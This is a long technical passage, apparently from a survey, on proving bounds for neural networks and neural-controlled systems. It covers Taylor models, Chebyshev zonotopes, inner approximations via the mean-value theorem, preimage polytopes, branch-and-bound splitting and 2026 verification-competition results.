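In practice every layer also adds a new error. If each of the eight steps adds a box of half-width e after rotating, these errors accumulate to a half-width of 36.2e with re-boxing, but 9.7e when each box is stored with its own matrix product. The second method treats the errors much as affine arithmetic treats noise variables.

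It has two limits. Only the linear part of each activation polynomial can act on the stored boxes, so POLAR still uses interval bounds in the nonlinear terms. POLAR also converts all the stored remainders to an ordinary interval at the network's output, so the next calculation of the plant treats the control's remainder as independent of the state's, as in the ±0.57 example above. The extra computing time grows with the square of the number of layers, because each new layer updates all the earlier matrices.

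Huang and colleagues measured the effect of each technique on a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables. A sigmoid network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons updated the controls every 0.1 seconds for five seconds. The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder at the end of the five seconds, using degree-4 polynomials. The starting radius applies to each position and velocity.

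| Starting radius | Taylor only | With Bernstein | With symbolic remainders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00049 | 0.00047 | 0.000062 | 0.000062 |
| 0.1 | 0.0016 | 0.0015 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | 0.00092 | 0.00081 |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | failed | 0.037 |

Symbolic remainders made the remainder five to eight times narrower. Bernstein polynomials made little difference for this smooth network except on the largest starting set, where the tool finished only with both techniques. Symbolic remainders also reduced the total running time, from 761 to 403 seconds at a radius of 0.2, because the solver had smaller sets to process.

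This was a large advance at the time. The full calculation with radius 0.4 took 21 minutes, while Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for the first three control steps, and its remainder reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. POLAR-Express later added parallel processing and a faster treatment of ReLU. In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools on plants with up to 12 state variables and found that it was the fastest and gave the tightest bounds overall.

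### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

Another approach uses a specialised method for each part, zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, and converts carefully between them. Christian Schilling and colleagues developed one such method, and the tool JuliaReach combines the same two representations.

Suppose the current state is x = t + 0.2t², with t in [−1, 1]. A zonotope can represent the linear term but not the square. Since t² lies in [0, 1], the verifier can replace 0.2t² with 0.1 + 0.1s, where s is a new noise variable in [−1, 1]. If the network again computes −x, its output is −0.1 − t − 0.1s.

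The next state is x + 0.5u. How tight its bounds are depends on what survives the conversion back:

| Information kept | Bounds on the next state |
|---|---|
| True range | [−0.4, 0.6] |
| Original Taylor model for x, and t shared with u | [−0.4, 0.7] |
| Only the separate intervals for x and u | [−1.4, 1.7] |

The network computes a control but doesn't change the state, so the verifier doesn't need to convert the state back from the zonotope. It can keep the state's original polynomial and attach the new control to it. The conversion then adds only the small error from the square.

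Every conversion also adds noise variables, so over many cycles a solver that keeps its description at a fixed size eventually has to merge some of them. Relatedly, Wang and colleagues class JuliaReach as a range method because they reserve the term "functional" for descriptions that use the starting state and time as variables throughout.

### Why shorter time steps can loosen the bounds

If a numerical method's error per step is proportional to hᵏ⁺¹ for steps of length h, the total error over a fixed time is roughly proportional to hᵏ and vanishes as h shrinks. But the loss from re-boxing doesn't vanish. For the rotating square, the excess after a full turn grows as the steps get shorter, approaching a factor of e^(2π), or about 535.

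The link between state and control causes the same problem. In the example with u = −x, a control period of δ seconds multiplies the true width by 1 − δ and the separately computed bound by 1 + δ. After five seconds, starting from [−1, 1], the half-widths are:

| Control period | Cycles | True half-width | Separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 10 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.1 s | 50 | 0.005 | 117 |
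| 0.01 s | 500 | 0.007 | 145 |

The controller works well at all three control periods, but the bounds get worse as it acts more often. Changing the control period also changes the system slightly, which explains the third column.

Shorter steps mean more conversions, so a verifier whose conversions discard information loses more of it. Ivanov and colleagues limit shrink wrapping for the same reason, since applying it too often removes useful information from the Taylor model. Very long steps are also a problem because the polynomial has to approximate the motion over a longer time. A verifier can use short steps safely if it keeps the dependence on earlier variables from one step to the next.

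### Taylor models joined to linear relaxation

In May 2026, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) introduced DiffReach, a tool that combines Taylor models for the plant with CROWN for the network. It builds on the fact that a linear Taylor model, c + Az plus a remainder interval, is a pair of linear bounds with the same slope. CROWN also produces linear bounds, so the two methods can exchange results without first converting them to intervals.

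CROWN normally takes a box as input, but the current state is a tilted set. DiffReach therefore adds the Taylor model to the front of the network as an extra linear layer. The extended network takes the variables z and the remainder r as inputs, and both range over boxes. DiffReach also forces CROWN's lower and upper bounds to have the same slope, so that the result is again a linear Taylor model. This removes some of the flexibility that comes from choosing each bound's slope separately.

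Shen and Chou write that earlier combinations, including POLAR, typically pass only intervals between the two parts. That criticism applies to tools that attach a range verifier to a solver, but POLAR passes Taylor models through the network itself. DiffReach has a limit similar to POLAR's, because it keeps the dependence on z but turns the contribution of r into an interval at the network's output.

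The main advance is speed. DiffReach keeps only linear terms and a few quadratic ones, so a graphics processor can handle many sets at once. Shen and Chou report these results for 100 time steps:

- **Six coupled quadrotors, 72 state variables, two seconds of motion:** the calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12 variables. On average, the position bounds were 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs.
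- **A ten-joint robot arm, 40 state variables, one second of motion:** the bounds on the position of the arm's tip were 1.75 and 1.96 times as wide as the simulated spread. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44 and took 0.39 seconds.

These two tests mainly show how the method scales with the size of the plant. Shen and Chou describe the swarm's 18 control inputs but no network that sets them, so the 72 variables are not directly comparable with the 12 in POLAR's closed-loop test. Random simulations also miss extreme cases, so the true overestimation is probably smaller than the ratios.

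Long horizons are still difficult when a network controls the system. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the median volume of the bounds was 1.9 times the simulated volume over the basic horizon and 18.6 times over one five times as long. These medians leave out the 42 per cent of runs in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight parts along the drone's three angles lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite bounds to 24 per cent.

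The tool is fast enough for planning as well as checking. When a real robot arm pushed a T-shaped object, the planner computed reachable sets and updated its plan about ten times a second. The guarantee covers the learned model of the object's motion, and it extends to the real object only if the model's error has a known bound.

### Chebyshev zonotopes and the ARCH problems

Taylor polynomials match a function at one point and become less accurate farther from it, which matters most when the set of states is wide. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, replace them with Chebyshev polynomials, which match the function at points spread across the interval.

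The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) shows why this helps. Like 1/(1 + x + 100x²) in the previous section, it has a denominator that is zero at certain complex numbers. The nearest are ±πi, so a Taylor series around 0 converges only up to a distance of π, about 3.14. On [−4, 4], raising the degree makes the largest error grow:

| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
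| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 0.00000000006 |

Xie and Alanwar prove that this limit applies to Taylor polynomials of every high degree, while a Chebyshev polynomial can cover any width if its degree is high enough. The required degree grows roughly in proportion to the width. The Taylor limit is tightest where a controller switches between two behaviours, and it shrinks as the switch becomes sharper. The choice between Taylor and Chebyshev makes no difference for functions that are already polynomials.

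Their method stores the states in *polynomial zonotopes*. These resemble ordinary zonotopes, but they allow noise variables to be multiplied together, so the sets can be curved. The rest of the calculation stays the same, so the two kinds of polynomial can be compared directly.

The comparison used problems from an older test suite and from ARCH, an annual competition for tools that verify dynamical systems, which has a category for neural controllers. One problem, TORA, has four state variables and describes a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. Its network acts every half second for ten cycles. On the published problems, every method proved the required property, and the Taylor and Chebyshev bounds agreed to eight significant digits because the starting sets are too small for the choice of polynomial to matter.

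Xie and Alanwar then enlarged TORA's starting set until the bounds diverged. With a sigmoid controller, degree-4 Taylor polynomials worked until the set was 76 times its published width, and Chebyshev polynomials until 102 times. With a tanh controller, the figures were 108 and 181. But under the competition's safety limit, which requires every state variable to stay between −2 and 2, both methods could handle equally large starting sets. The system's real motion determines that size, so tighter bounds cannot increase it.

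These proofs cover only a discrete-time version of the plant, in which a standard integration formula computes each step. They don't account for the formula's error, so they are weaker than Verisig 2.0's or POLAR's bounds on continuous motion. The size of Chebyshev's advantage depends on how well the Taylor method estimates its errors. When Xie and Alanwar improved those estimates, Chebyshev's lead on some of their other systems fell from 33–38 per cent to 9–22 per cent.

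In theory, Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4 can make the error bound for a single activation 16 times smaller, a far larger gain than in any of the closed loops. Xie and Alanwar attribute the difference to the remainders, which their method encloses in a new axis-aligned box at every step. In some tests these boxes grew very large even though the true set was shrinking to a point. Xie and Alanwar propose using Lohner's rotating coordinates instead.

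## How can one prove that a network really reaches certain outputs?

An outer approximation proves that no input in the box leads to an output outside a certain set. An inner approximation must prove that, for every value in the set, some input in the box produces it. If the network has one output, evaluating it at two inputs is enough to prove this. Proving this for several outputs together is much harder, and existing methods often return an empty set.

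### A lower bound on the slope

Goubault and Putot derive both sides from bounds on a function's slope. Take a function f of one input, on an interval with centre c and half-width r. Suppose the absolute value of its slope always lies between m and M. By the mean-value theorem, f(x) − f(c) equals (x − c) times the slope at some point between c and x.

1. Since x is at most r away from c and the slope is at most M, f(x) is at most Mr away from f(c). The range therefore lies inside [f(c) − Mr, f(c) + Mr].
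2. If m is positive, the slope is never zero. A continuous slope then cannot change sign, so f rises throughout the interval or falls throughout.
3. If f rises, its value at the right end is at least f(c) + mr, and its value at the left end is at most f(c) − mr. If it falls, the ends swap roles.
4. A continuous function takes every value between its values at the two ends. The range therefore contains [f(c) − mr, f(c) + mr].

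For x² − x on [2, 3], the slope 2x − 1 lies in [3, 5], the value at the centre is 3.75 and the half-width r is 0.5. The inner interval is 3.75 ± 3r = [2.25, 5.25] and the outer one is 3.75 ± 5r = [1.25, 6.25]. The true range, [2, 6], contains the inner interval and lies inside the outer one.

With several inputs, each contributes its slope bound times its half-width. For example, x₂² − 2x₁ with both inputs in [2, 3] has the value 1.25 at the centre. Its slope in x₂ lies in [4, 6], and its slope in x₁ is −2, with absolute value 2. The inner interval is therefore 1.25 ± (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = [−1.75, 4.25] and the outer one is 1.25 ± (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = [−2.75, 5.25], while the true range is [−2, 5].

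Ordinary interval arithmetic is enough to compute the inner interval, because m comes from an outer approximation of the slope. If rounding means we only know that f(c) lies between p and q, the inner interval becomes [q − mr, p + mr]. Looser calculations shrink this interval but never make it wrong.

Goubault and Putot build on work by Alexandre Goldsztejn, who proved a version of the theorem for generalised intervals (intervals whose endpoints may be in reverse order). In their 2019 paper, *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*, they do the x² − x calculation with these intervals. The input [3, 2] gives [5.25, 2.25], and the reversed endpoints mark this result as an inner interval.

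### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with one input x and two tanh neurons, whose output is tanh(2x) − 0.5 tanh(x). Let x range over [0, 0.2]. The slope of tanh(z) is 1 − tanh²(z), so the slope of the output is

2(1 − tanh²(2x)) − 0.5(1 − tanh²(x)).

Interval arithmetic bounds the first term by [1.711, 2] and the second by [0.481, 0.5], so the slope lies in [1.211, 1.519]. The output at the centre, x = 0.1, is 0.1475. Multiplying the slope bounds by the half-width 0.1 gives the two intervals from the theorem:

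| Method | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Plain interval arithmetic | [−0.099, 0.380] | 0.479 |
| Mean-value theorem, outer | [−0.004, 0.299] | 0.304 |
| True range | [0, 0.281] | 0.281 |
| Mean-value theorem, inner | [0.026, 0.269] | 0.242 |

These intervals settle some properties and leave others open:

- **Always below 0.32:** proved, because the outer interval ends at 0.299. Plain interval arithmetic could not prove this.
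- **Always below 0.25:** refuted, because the inner interval contains values up to 0.269.
- **Always below 0.29:** undecided, because 0.29 lies between 0.269 and 0.299. (The property is true.)

The true range is at least 0.242 wide, so the outer interval, which is 0.304 wide, overestimates its width by at most about 25 per cent. The actual overestimate is 8 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for plain interval arithmetic.

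### When the slope may be zero

If the slope can be zero, then m = 0 and the inner interval shrinks to the single value f(c). Any uncertainty about f(c) makes the interval empty. This is unavoidable for an argument based only on slope bounds, since a function with zero slope everywhere takes just one value.

The inner interval can shrink to a single point even when the true slope never reaches zero. On [0, 0.7], the slope of the two-neuron network falls from 1.5 to 0.115, so it stays positive. But interval arithmetic treats the two tanh terms as independent and gives the slope a lower bound of −0.068. The inner interval then contains only f(0.35) ≈ 0.436, although the true range is [0, 0.583]. The dependency problem, which makes outer sets too large, also makes inner sets too small.

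*Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2021) proposes two remedies. One is to move outwards from the centre in short steps, bound the slope separately for each step, and add up the changes. This works as long as the slope keeps its sign. At each distance from the centre, the formula uses the weakest slope bound on any side. With two steps in each direction, it gives [0.377, 0.496] for the network on [0, 0.7]. Separate slope bounds to the left and right of the centre would give [0.076, 0.503].

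Their other remedy keeps the linear part of the function exact and treats only the curvature as an error. They test it on x³ + x² + x + 1 for x between −¼ and ¼, where the true range is about [0.797, 1.328]:

1. The linear part, 1 + x, reaches every value in [0.75, 1.25].
2. The remaining terms add something between 0 and 0.109.
3. To be sure of reaching a value despite this unknown addition, the method moves the lower end up by 0.109. The upper end stays where it is. The result is about [0.859, 1.25].

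This covers 74 per cent of the true range, while their basic slope method gives [0.875, 1.125], or 47 per cent.

### Two witnesses prove an interval

The last step of the mean-value proof also works without slope bounds. A straight line inside the input box joins any two inputs. If a continuous network returns p at one input and q at the other, its output must take every value between p and q along that line. Evaluating the network at these two inputs is therefore enough to prove the inner interval [p, q].

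For the two-neuron network on [0, 0.2], evaluating the network at 0 and 0.2 gives 0 and 0.281, the endpoints of the exact range. On [0, 0.7], where the slope method found a single value, the inputs 0 and 0.7 give the exact range [0, 0.583]. For a single output, the mean-value theorem never gives a larger inner interval than two well-chosen witnesses, apart from rounding. Its proof shows that the function reaches or passes f(c) ± mr at two particular inputs, so one can evaluate the function at those inputs instead.

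An adversarial attack can supply one of the witnesses. Suppose the original image has a margin of 2 and an attack finds a permitted change with a margin of −0.3. Because a classifier's margin is a continuous function of the image, the network reaches every margin from −0.3 to 2 inside the input box. The attack supplies the inner side of a two-sided certificate, and a verifier can supply the outer side. A second attack that searches for large margins can extend the inner interval upwards.

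The proof depends only on evaluating the network at the inputs the attack finds, so the attack itself doesn't have to be trusted. A weak attack gives an inner interval that is short but still correct. Following the slope helps much more when there are many inputs, because the outputs at random samples then cover only a small part of the range. For a linear function, moving every pixel to its limit in the direction of the slope immediately finds one end of the range, and moving every pixel the other way finds the other end. On a real network the slope changes from place to place, so the search may miss the extremes.

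The witness argument needs only continuity, so it also covers ReLU networks.

### Several outputs at once

Witnesses prove much less when a network has two outputs. Suppose both outputs equal x₁ + x₂, with each input in [−1, 1]. Each output covers [−2, 2], but the two are always equal, so the network never produces (2, −2). The output pairs along the line between two inputs still form a connected path, but that path doesn't fill a rectangle of output pairs.

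Goubault and Putot solve this by assigning each input to one output. The input must be able to bring its output to the target value whatever values the other inputs take. They call the values an output can reach this way its *robust range*. The inputs assigned to an output widen its inner interval by their smallest guaranteed effect, and the other inputs narrow it by their largest possible effect.

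In the earlier example, x₂² − 2x₁, suppose x₂ is the steering input and x₁ is the disturbance. The guaranteed effect of x₂ is 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the largest effect of x₁ is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the robust inner interval is 1.25 ± (2 − 1) = [0.25, 2.25]. The true robust range, the set of values that some x₂ can produce whatever x₁ is, is [0, 3].

Their example with two outputs uses the functions

- f₁ = 5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4
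- f₂ = x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4

with both inputs in [0.9, 1.1]. Both outputs are 0 at the centre. The proof that they fill a square around this point runs as follows:

1. The slope of f₁ in x₁ is at least 6.8, so x₁ can shift f₁ by at least 0.68 in either direction.
2. The slope of f₁ in x₂ is at most 0.4 in absolute value, so x₂ can disturb f₁ by at most 0.04.
3. Whatever x₂ is, x₁ can therefore bring f₁ to any target in [−0.64, 0.64]. By symmetry, x₂ can do the same for f₂ whatever x₁ is.
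4. Fix a pair of targets. For any point (x₁, x₂) in the box, replace x₁ with the value that brings f₁ to its target given the old x₂, and replace x₂ with the value that brings f₂ to its target given the old x₁. This defines a continuous map from the box into itself.
5. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves at least one point unchanged. At that point, both outputs are on target at the same time.

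The proof needs a fixed point because correcting one output changes the other. It shows that the functions reach every pair in the square [−0.64, 0.64]², while the outer approximation is [−0.96, 0.96]². The proof would fail if we used x₂ to control f₁ and x₁ to control f₂, because the slopes of f₁ in x₂ and of f₂ in x₁ may be zero.

For some functions, no assignment works in the original coordinates. Goubault and Putot give the example f₁ = 2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1 and f₂ = x₁² + x₂² − 2 on the same input box. The guaranteed shift in f₂ from x₂ is only 0.18, while x₁ may disturb f₂ by up to 0.22. The joint inner box is empty even though the separate inner intervals are wide.

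The remedy resembles Lohner's moving coordinates. Multiplying the outputs by the inverse of the slope matrix at the centre gives two new outputs, each depending almost entirely on one input. The inner box then has half-widths of 0.080 and 0.085, compared with 0.120 and 0.115 for the outer box. In the original coordinates, the inner set is a parallelogram with about half the area of the outer one.

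A change of coordinates cannot help when a network has more outputs than inputs. For example, a network with two inputs and three outputs can reach at most a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface contains no box with positive volume.

### RINO and its empty inner sets

Goubault and Putot's tool RINO, described in their paper *RINO*, applies these ideas to systems that a neural network controls over time. It treats the state at a given moment as a function of the starting state. It uses affine arithmetic and Taylor expansions in time to compute outer bounds on this function and its slopes, then applies the theorem to get an inner interval for each state variable.

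RINO computes the inner interval separately at each time from these outer bounds, so the interval can be empty at one time and non-empty later. Goubault and Putot also describe a method that uses each inner set as the input to the next step, but it must stop as soon as a set is empty.

The tests of RINO covered 14 combinations of plant and controller, with 40 state variables in total. At the final time, RINO found a non-empty inner interval for 15 of the 40 variables. Three of these 15 describe the leading car in a cruise-control problem, and the network doesn't influence that car. RINO therefore succeeded for only 12 of the 37 variables that the network does influence. The table gives some examples.

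| Problem and variable | Outer interval | Inner interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, position of the following car | [159.88, 161.02] | [160.03, 160.87] |
| Cart on a spring (TORA), second variable | [−0.808, −0.780] | [−0.804, −0.785] |
| Cart on a spring (TORA), third variable | [−0.372, −0.343] | empty |
| Mountain car in discrete time, position | [−0.871, −0.683] | [−0.825, −0.730] |
| Problem B1 with sigmoid controller, first variable | [0.102, 0.153] | [0.121, 0.134] |

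An empty inner interval means only that the slope bounds could not prove any value reachable, so the outer interval may still be tight. By the witness argument, two trajectories from different starting states would give a non-empty inner interval for any single variable, if a solver can bound each trajectory tightly enough to separate their final values. The slope method is more useful for joint sets and for systems with disturbances, where two trajectories prove too little.

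Joint sets were a problem even in B1, which has only two state variables. Simulations show that its possible states lie almost on a curve, so there is hardly any area for an inner set to fill. Shortening the time step from 0.05 to 0.01 didn't help. The outer interval in the last row of the table widened from 0.052 to 0.094, and the inner interval disappeared.

The inner intervals were still useful for refuting a property. In B1, Goubault and Putot asked whether the first variable always stays below 1. The outer approximation extended past 1 at some times, which could have been a false alarm, but the inner one did too, which proved that the property was violated.

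RINO's outer bounds were about as tight as those of Verisig 2.0, which computes no inner sets. RINO was 39 to 501 times as fast, even counting the time it spent computing inner sets. It handles only differentiable activations, such as tanh and sigmoid.

### From outputs back to inputs

One can also work backward from a set of outputs to its *preimage*, the set of inputs in the box that lead to those outputs. An inner approximation of the preimage contains only inputs that lead to those outputs, and an outer approximation contains all such inputs.

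Inner approximations are easier to prove here than for a range. For a range, every value needs some input that produces it. For a preimage, every input in the set has to satisfy a condition, which is the kind of statement that outer methods prove. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023), by Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, uses linear relaxation for this purpose. Suppose a network's output lies between two linear functions of its inputs:

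- Where the lower function is at least 0, so is the output. These inputs form an inner approximation of the set where the output is at least 0.
- Where the output is at least 0, so is the upper function. The inputs for which the upper function is at least 0 therefore form an outer approximation.

For the two-neuron network on [0, 0.2], the output is at least 1.406x and at most 1.428x + 0.005. Suppose we want to know which inputs give an output of at least 0.2. The lower bound reaches 0.2 for all x from 0.143 upwards, so all of these inputs do. The upper bound reaches 0.2 only for x above 0.136, so no input below that does. The true threshold is about 0.138.

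When there are several conditions, such as one score exceeding three others, each contributes one linear inequality, and together the inequalities define a flat-sided region, or *polytope*. A single polytope is usually a poor fit, so *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the input box into parts (discussed in the next section) and computes a polytope in each. It also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to make inner polytopes as large as possible and outer ones as small as possible.

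The method was compared with an exact one on two problems. In one, a network assigns a vehicle's position to one of four parking spaces. In the other, nine networks are used to avoid aircraft collisions. The table shows averages, and the last column gives the volume of each set divided by the estimated volume of the true preimage.

| Problem | Method | Polytopes | Seconds | Relative volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
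| Parking | Exact | 13 | 3,175 | 1 |
| Parking | Inner | 4 | 1.1 | 0.945 |
| Parking | Outer | 4 | 1.1 | 1.081 |
| Aircraft | Exact | 131 | 6,363 | 1 |
| Aircraft | Inner | 15 | 10.8 | 0.908 |
| Aircraft | Outer | 1 | 1.0 | 1.041 |

A preimage can be more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. For one controller that balances a pole on a cart, α,β-CROWN correctly reported that a property failed somewhere in the input box. PREMAP found two polytopes in which the property certainly holds, and together they covered about 95 per cent of the inputs that satisfy it. If the chosen outputs are the unsafe ones, any non-empty inner approximation of the preimage proves that the network can reach them, because every input in it produces an unsafe output.

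PREMAP proves that its polytopes are correct, but it estimates their volumes from random samples. For example, α,β-CROWN could not decide whether a digit classifier was robust when each input pixel could change by up to 0.04. PREMAP's polytopes covered 100 per cent of the sampled inputs, but this doesn't prove robustness, because random sampling could miss a small set of misclassified images that an attacker could still find easily.

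In *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) extended PREMAP to convolutional networks and added confidence intervals for the volumes. They tested the new version, PREMAP2, on patch attacks, in which an attacker can give the pixels in a small rectangle any colours. On a convolutional network that recognises traffic signs, with a limit of ten minutes per image, PREMAP2 found an inner approximation with at least 90 per cent of the preimage's volume in 70 per cent of cases, up from 36 per cent for PREMAP. It found an outer approximation with at most 110 per cent of the volume in 94 per cent of cases, up from 89 per cent.

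The outer approximation was easier largely because most patches don't change the classification. The preimage therefore nearly fills the input box, so the box itself is a good outer approximation.

Björklund and colleagues also applied inner and outer approximations to a small network trained to recognise inputs unlike its training data. Inputs outside the outer approximation of the "familiar" region are certified outliers, while inputs inside the inner approximation are certified non-outliers. An earlier method could certify only the outliers. Both certificates concern the network's classification, which may be wrong.

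Björklund and colleagues also compared how often a network predicts a high income for men and for women. On average, the bounds on these shares were 0.669 to 0.685 for men and 0.511 to 0.532 for women. The researchers conclude that the network always violates a fairness limit of 0.15. If the limit applies to the difference between the shares, as their discussion of a smaller network suggests, these averages don't support that conclusion, because the difference could be anywhere from 0.137 to 0.174.

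## What does it cost to close the gap between the two bounds?

A verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the input box, bounding each part separately and keeping the weakest bounds. For a network with about five inputs, this often proves or disproves a property within two minutes. With more inputs or more unstable neurons, the number of parts can grow exponentially, so practical tools are designed to split as little as possible.

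### A race between a bound and a witness

*Branch and bound* searches for the smallest value of a function, such as a classifier's margin, over an input box:

1. Compute a proved lower bound on the function for each part of the box.
2. Evaluate the function at some inputs and remember the lowest value found. The input that gives it is the best witness so far.
3. Discard every part whose lower bound is at least as high as this value, because it cannot contain a lower one.
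4. Split one of the remaining parts and repeat.

The minimum always lies between the lowest bound on any remaining part and the value at the best witness. For example, the function x² − x on [0, 1] has its minimum, −0.25, at x = 0.5. Interval arithmetic on the whole box gives a lower bound of −1, so with x = 0.5 as the witness the gap is 0.75. Splitting the box into halves reduces the gap to 0.5, and splitting it into quarters reduces it to 0.25. The verifier can then discard the first quarter, because its lower bound of −0.25 is no lower than the witness's value.

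Robustness depends only on the sign of the smallest margin, so the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a witness with a negative margin or proves a positive lower bound for every part. Cases are hard when the smallest margin is close to zero, because both searches then have to get very close to that minimum.

### Approximation order

How quickly splitting tightens the bounds depends on the method's *approximation order*. In Neumaier's definition, a method has order s if, for every box of width at most ε inside some fixed region, its outer approximation is at most Cεˢ wider than the true range. The constant C must be the same for all these boxes, because splitting produces boxes in new places.

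Interval arithmetic has order one under mild conditions, so halving the width of the boxes roughly halves the overestimation. Centred forms have order two, so halving the width divides the overestimation by about four. They multiply a bound on the slope by the distance from the centre, and both the distance and the uncertainty about the slope shrink with the box. Slope bounds for networks also tighten on smaller regions. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani compute proved upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. Their bounds approach the exact slope at a single point when the region is small enough.

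The difference between the two orders is large when a property holds only narrowly. Suppose we want to prove that x² − x + 0.2501 is positive on [0, 1], where its minimum is 0.0001. With repeated halving, interval arithmetic needs boxes of width 1/16,384 near the minimum, but a centred form can use boxes of width 1/128.

### The cluster effect

Splitting is least effective around a minimum. The function is nearly flat there, so neighbouring boxes contain values only slightly above the minimum and the verifier can't discard them. Global optimisation researchers call this the *cluster effect*. Neumaier credits Kearfott and Du with explaining it.

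The table shows it for x² − x on [0, 1], again with x = 0.5 as the witness and boxes of equal width.

| Box width | Gap, interval | Boxes left, interval | Gap, centred form | Boxes left, centred form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.031 | 2 |
| 1/16 | 0.063 | 7 | 0.0020 | 2 |
| 1/64 | 0.016 | 15 | 0.00012 | 2 |
| 1/256 | 0.0039 | 31 | 0.0000076 | 2 |

A rough calculation shows how the number of remaining boxes depends on their width h. Near a smooth minimum, a function typically rises with the square of the distance D from that minimum. The verifier can discard a box once D² exceeds the overestimation, which is about hˢ for a method of order s. The remaining boxes therefore lie within a distance of about h^(s/2) of the minimum. With n inputs, their number is proportional to (h^(s/2)/h)ⁿ.

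- **Order one:** the number grows like h^(−n/2) as the boxes shrink.
- **Order two:** h cancels out, so the number stays about the same at every box width, but it is exponential in n. For a sum of ten terms like x² − x, each with its own variable, a centred form leaves at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 boxes around the minimum.
- **Order three:** the cluster disappears once the boxes are small enough, unless the function is extremely flat in some direction.

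Order three is hard to achieve with many inputs. Even with a Taylor model of high degree, the verifier still has to bound the polynomial, and simple ways of doing that have order two. Computing the exact range of the quadratic part would give order three, but with n inputs, one method for this may have to solve as many as 3ⁿ systems of linear equations.

Neumaier cites a theorem by Vladik Kreinovich that, for boxes of width ε, computing the range to within cε² is NP-hard when the constant c is small enough. This suggests that no efficient method can close the gap in general. Centred forms efficiently achieve an error of order ε², which is consistent with the theorem because their constant can be large. The exponent two is sharp, since efficient methods can achieve any lower order with an arbitrarily small constant.

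### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

Halving every input interval produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes for a network with 5 inputs, but 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for one that takes a 784-pixel image. A verifier can instead split one input at a time, but halving a single pixel's interval usually changes the bounds very little.

In a ReLU network, a linear relaxation loses precision only at the unstable neurons. The verifier can therefore also pick one of them and consider an active case, where its input z is at least 0, and an inactive case, where z is at most 0. The neuron is linear in both cases, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

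Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) with x in [−1, 1]. Its smallest output is 0, but the best linear relaxation only proves a lower bound of −0.25. Splitting on the first neuron gives:

- **Active:** x lies in [0, 1], so the second neuron's input lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. The new upper line for that neuron is 0.5x, and the output is at least x − 0.5x, which is never negative.
- **Inactive:** x lies in [−1, 0]. Both neurons return 0, so the output is 0.

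A single split has closed the gap. This network has only one input, so the split also divides the input interval. With many inputs, the boundary between the cases cuts through the input box at an angle, so the parts are no longer boxes. α,β-CROWN can handle this without changing the box. In the active case, where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the function, so any lower bound on the result over the whole box is also a lower bound on the original function in that case. The verifier optimizes β to make this bound as high as possible.

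Neuron splitting must eventually finish, because fixing the state of every neuron leaves a linear problem that a solver can solve exactly. But k unstable neurons have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states, which is about a million for 20 neurons and 10³⁰ for 100. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, points out that the verifier can close a split case only after closing all its subcases. He proposes reusing facts proved earlier in the search. For example, if the verifier proves that neuron A can't be active while neuron B is inactive, it can skip every later case with that combination.

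Whether it is better to split inputs or neurons depends on the network. The ACAS Xu networks, which give advice for avoiding aircraft collisions, have 300 neurons but only five inputs, so splitting inputs is attractive. Ladner and colleagues report that the tool PyRAT splits inputs for small networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks, while the tool CORA splits both at once. For smooth activations such as tanh, splitting a neuron's interval tightens the relaxation but never makes it exact.

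How much computation neuron splitting takes also depends on how the network is written. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. On 120 tasks that mixed original and rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN solved all of them, but PyRAT solved only 94.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, tests these methods under fixed time limits. In July 2026 its main track had 3,373 tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a cloud machine with one graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties (58.8 per cent), refuted 1,182 (35.0 per cent), left 208 undecided (6.2 per cent) and gave one wrong answer.

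The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks. Where the report gives only a total time budget, the limit is an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per task | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
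| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
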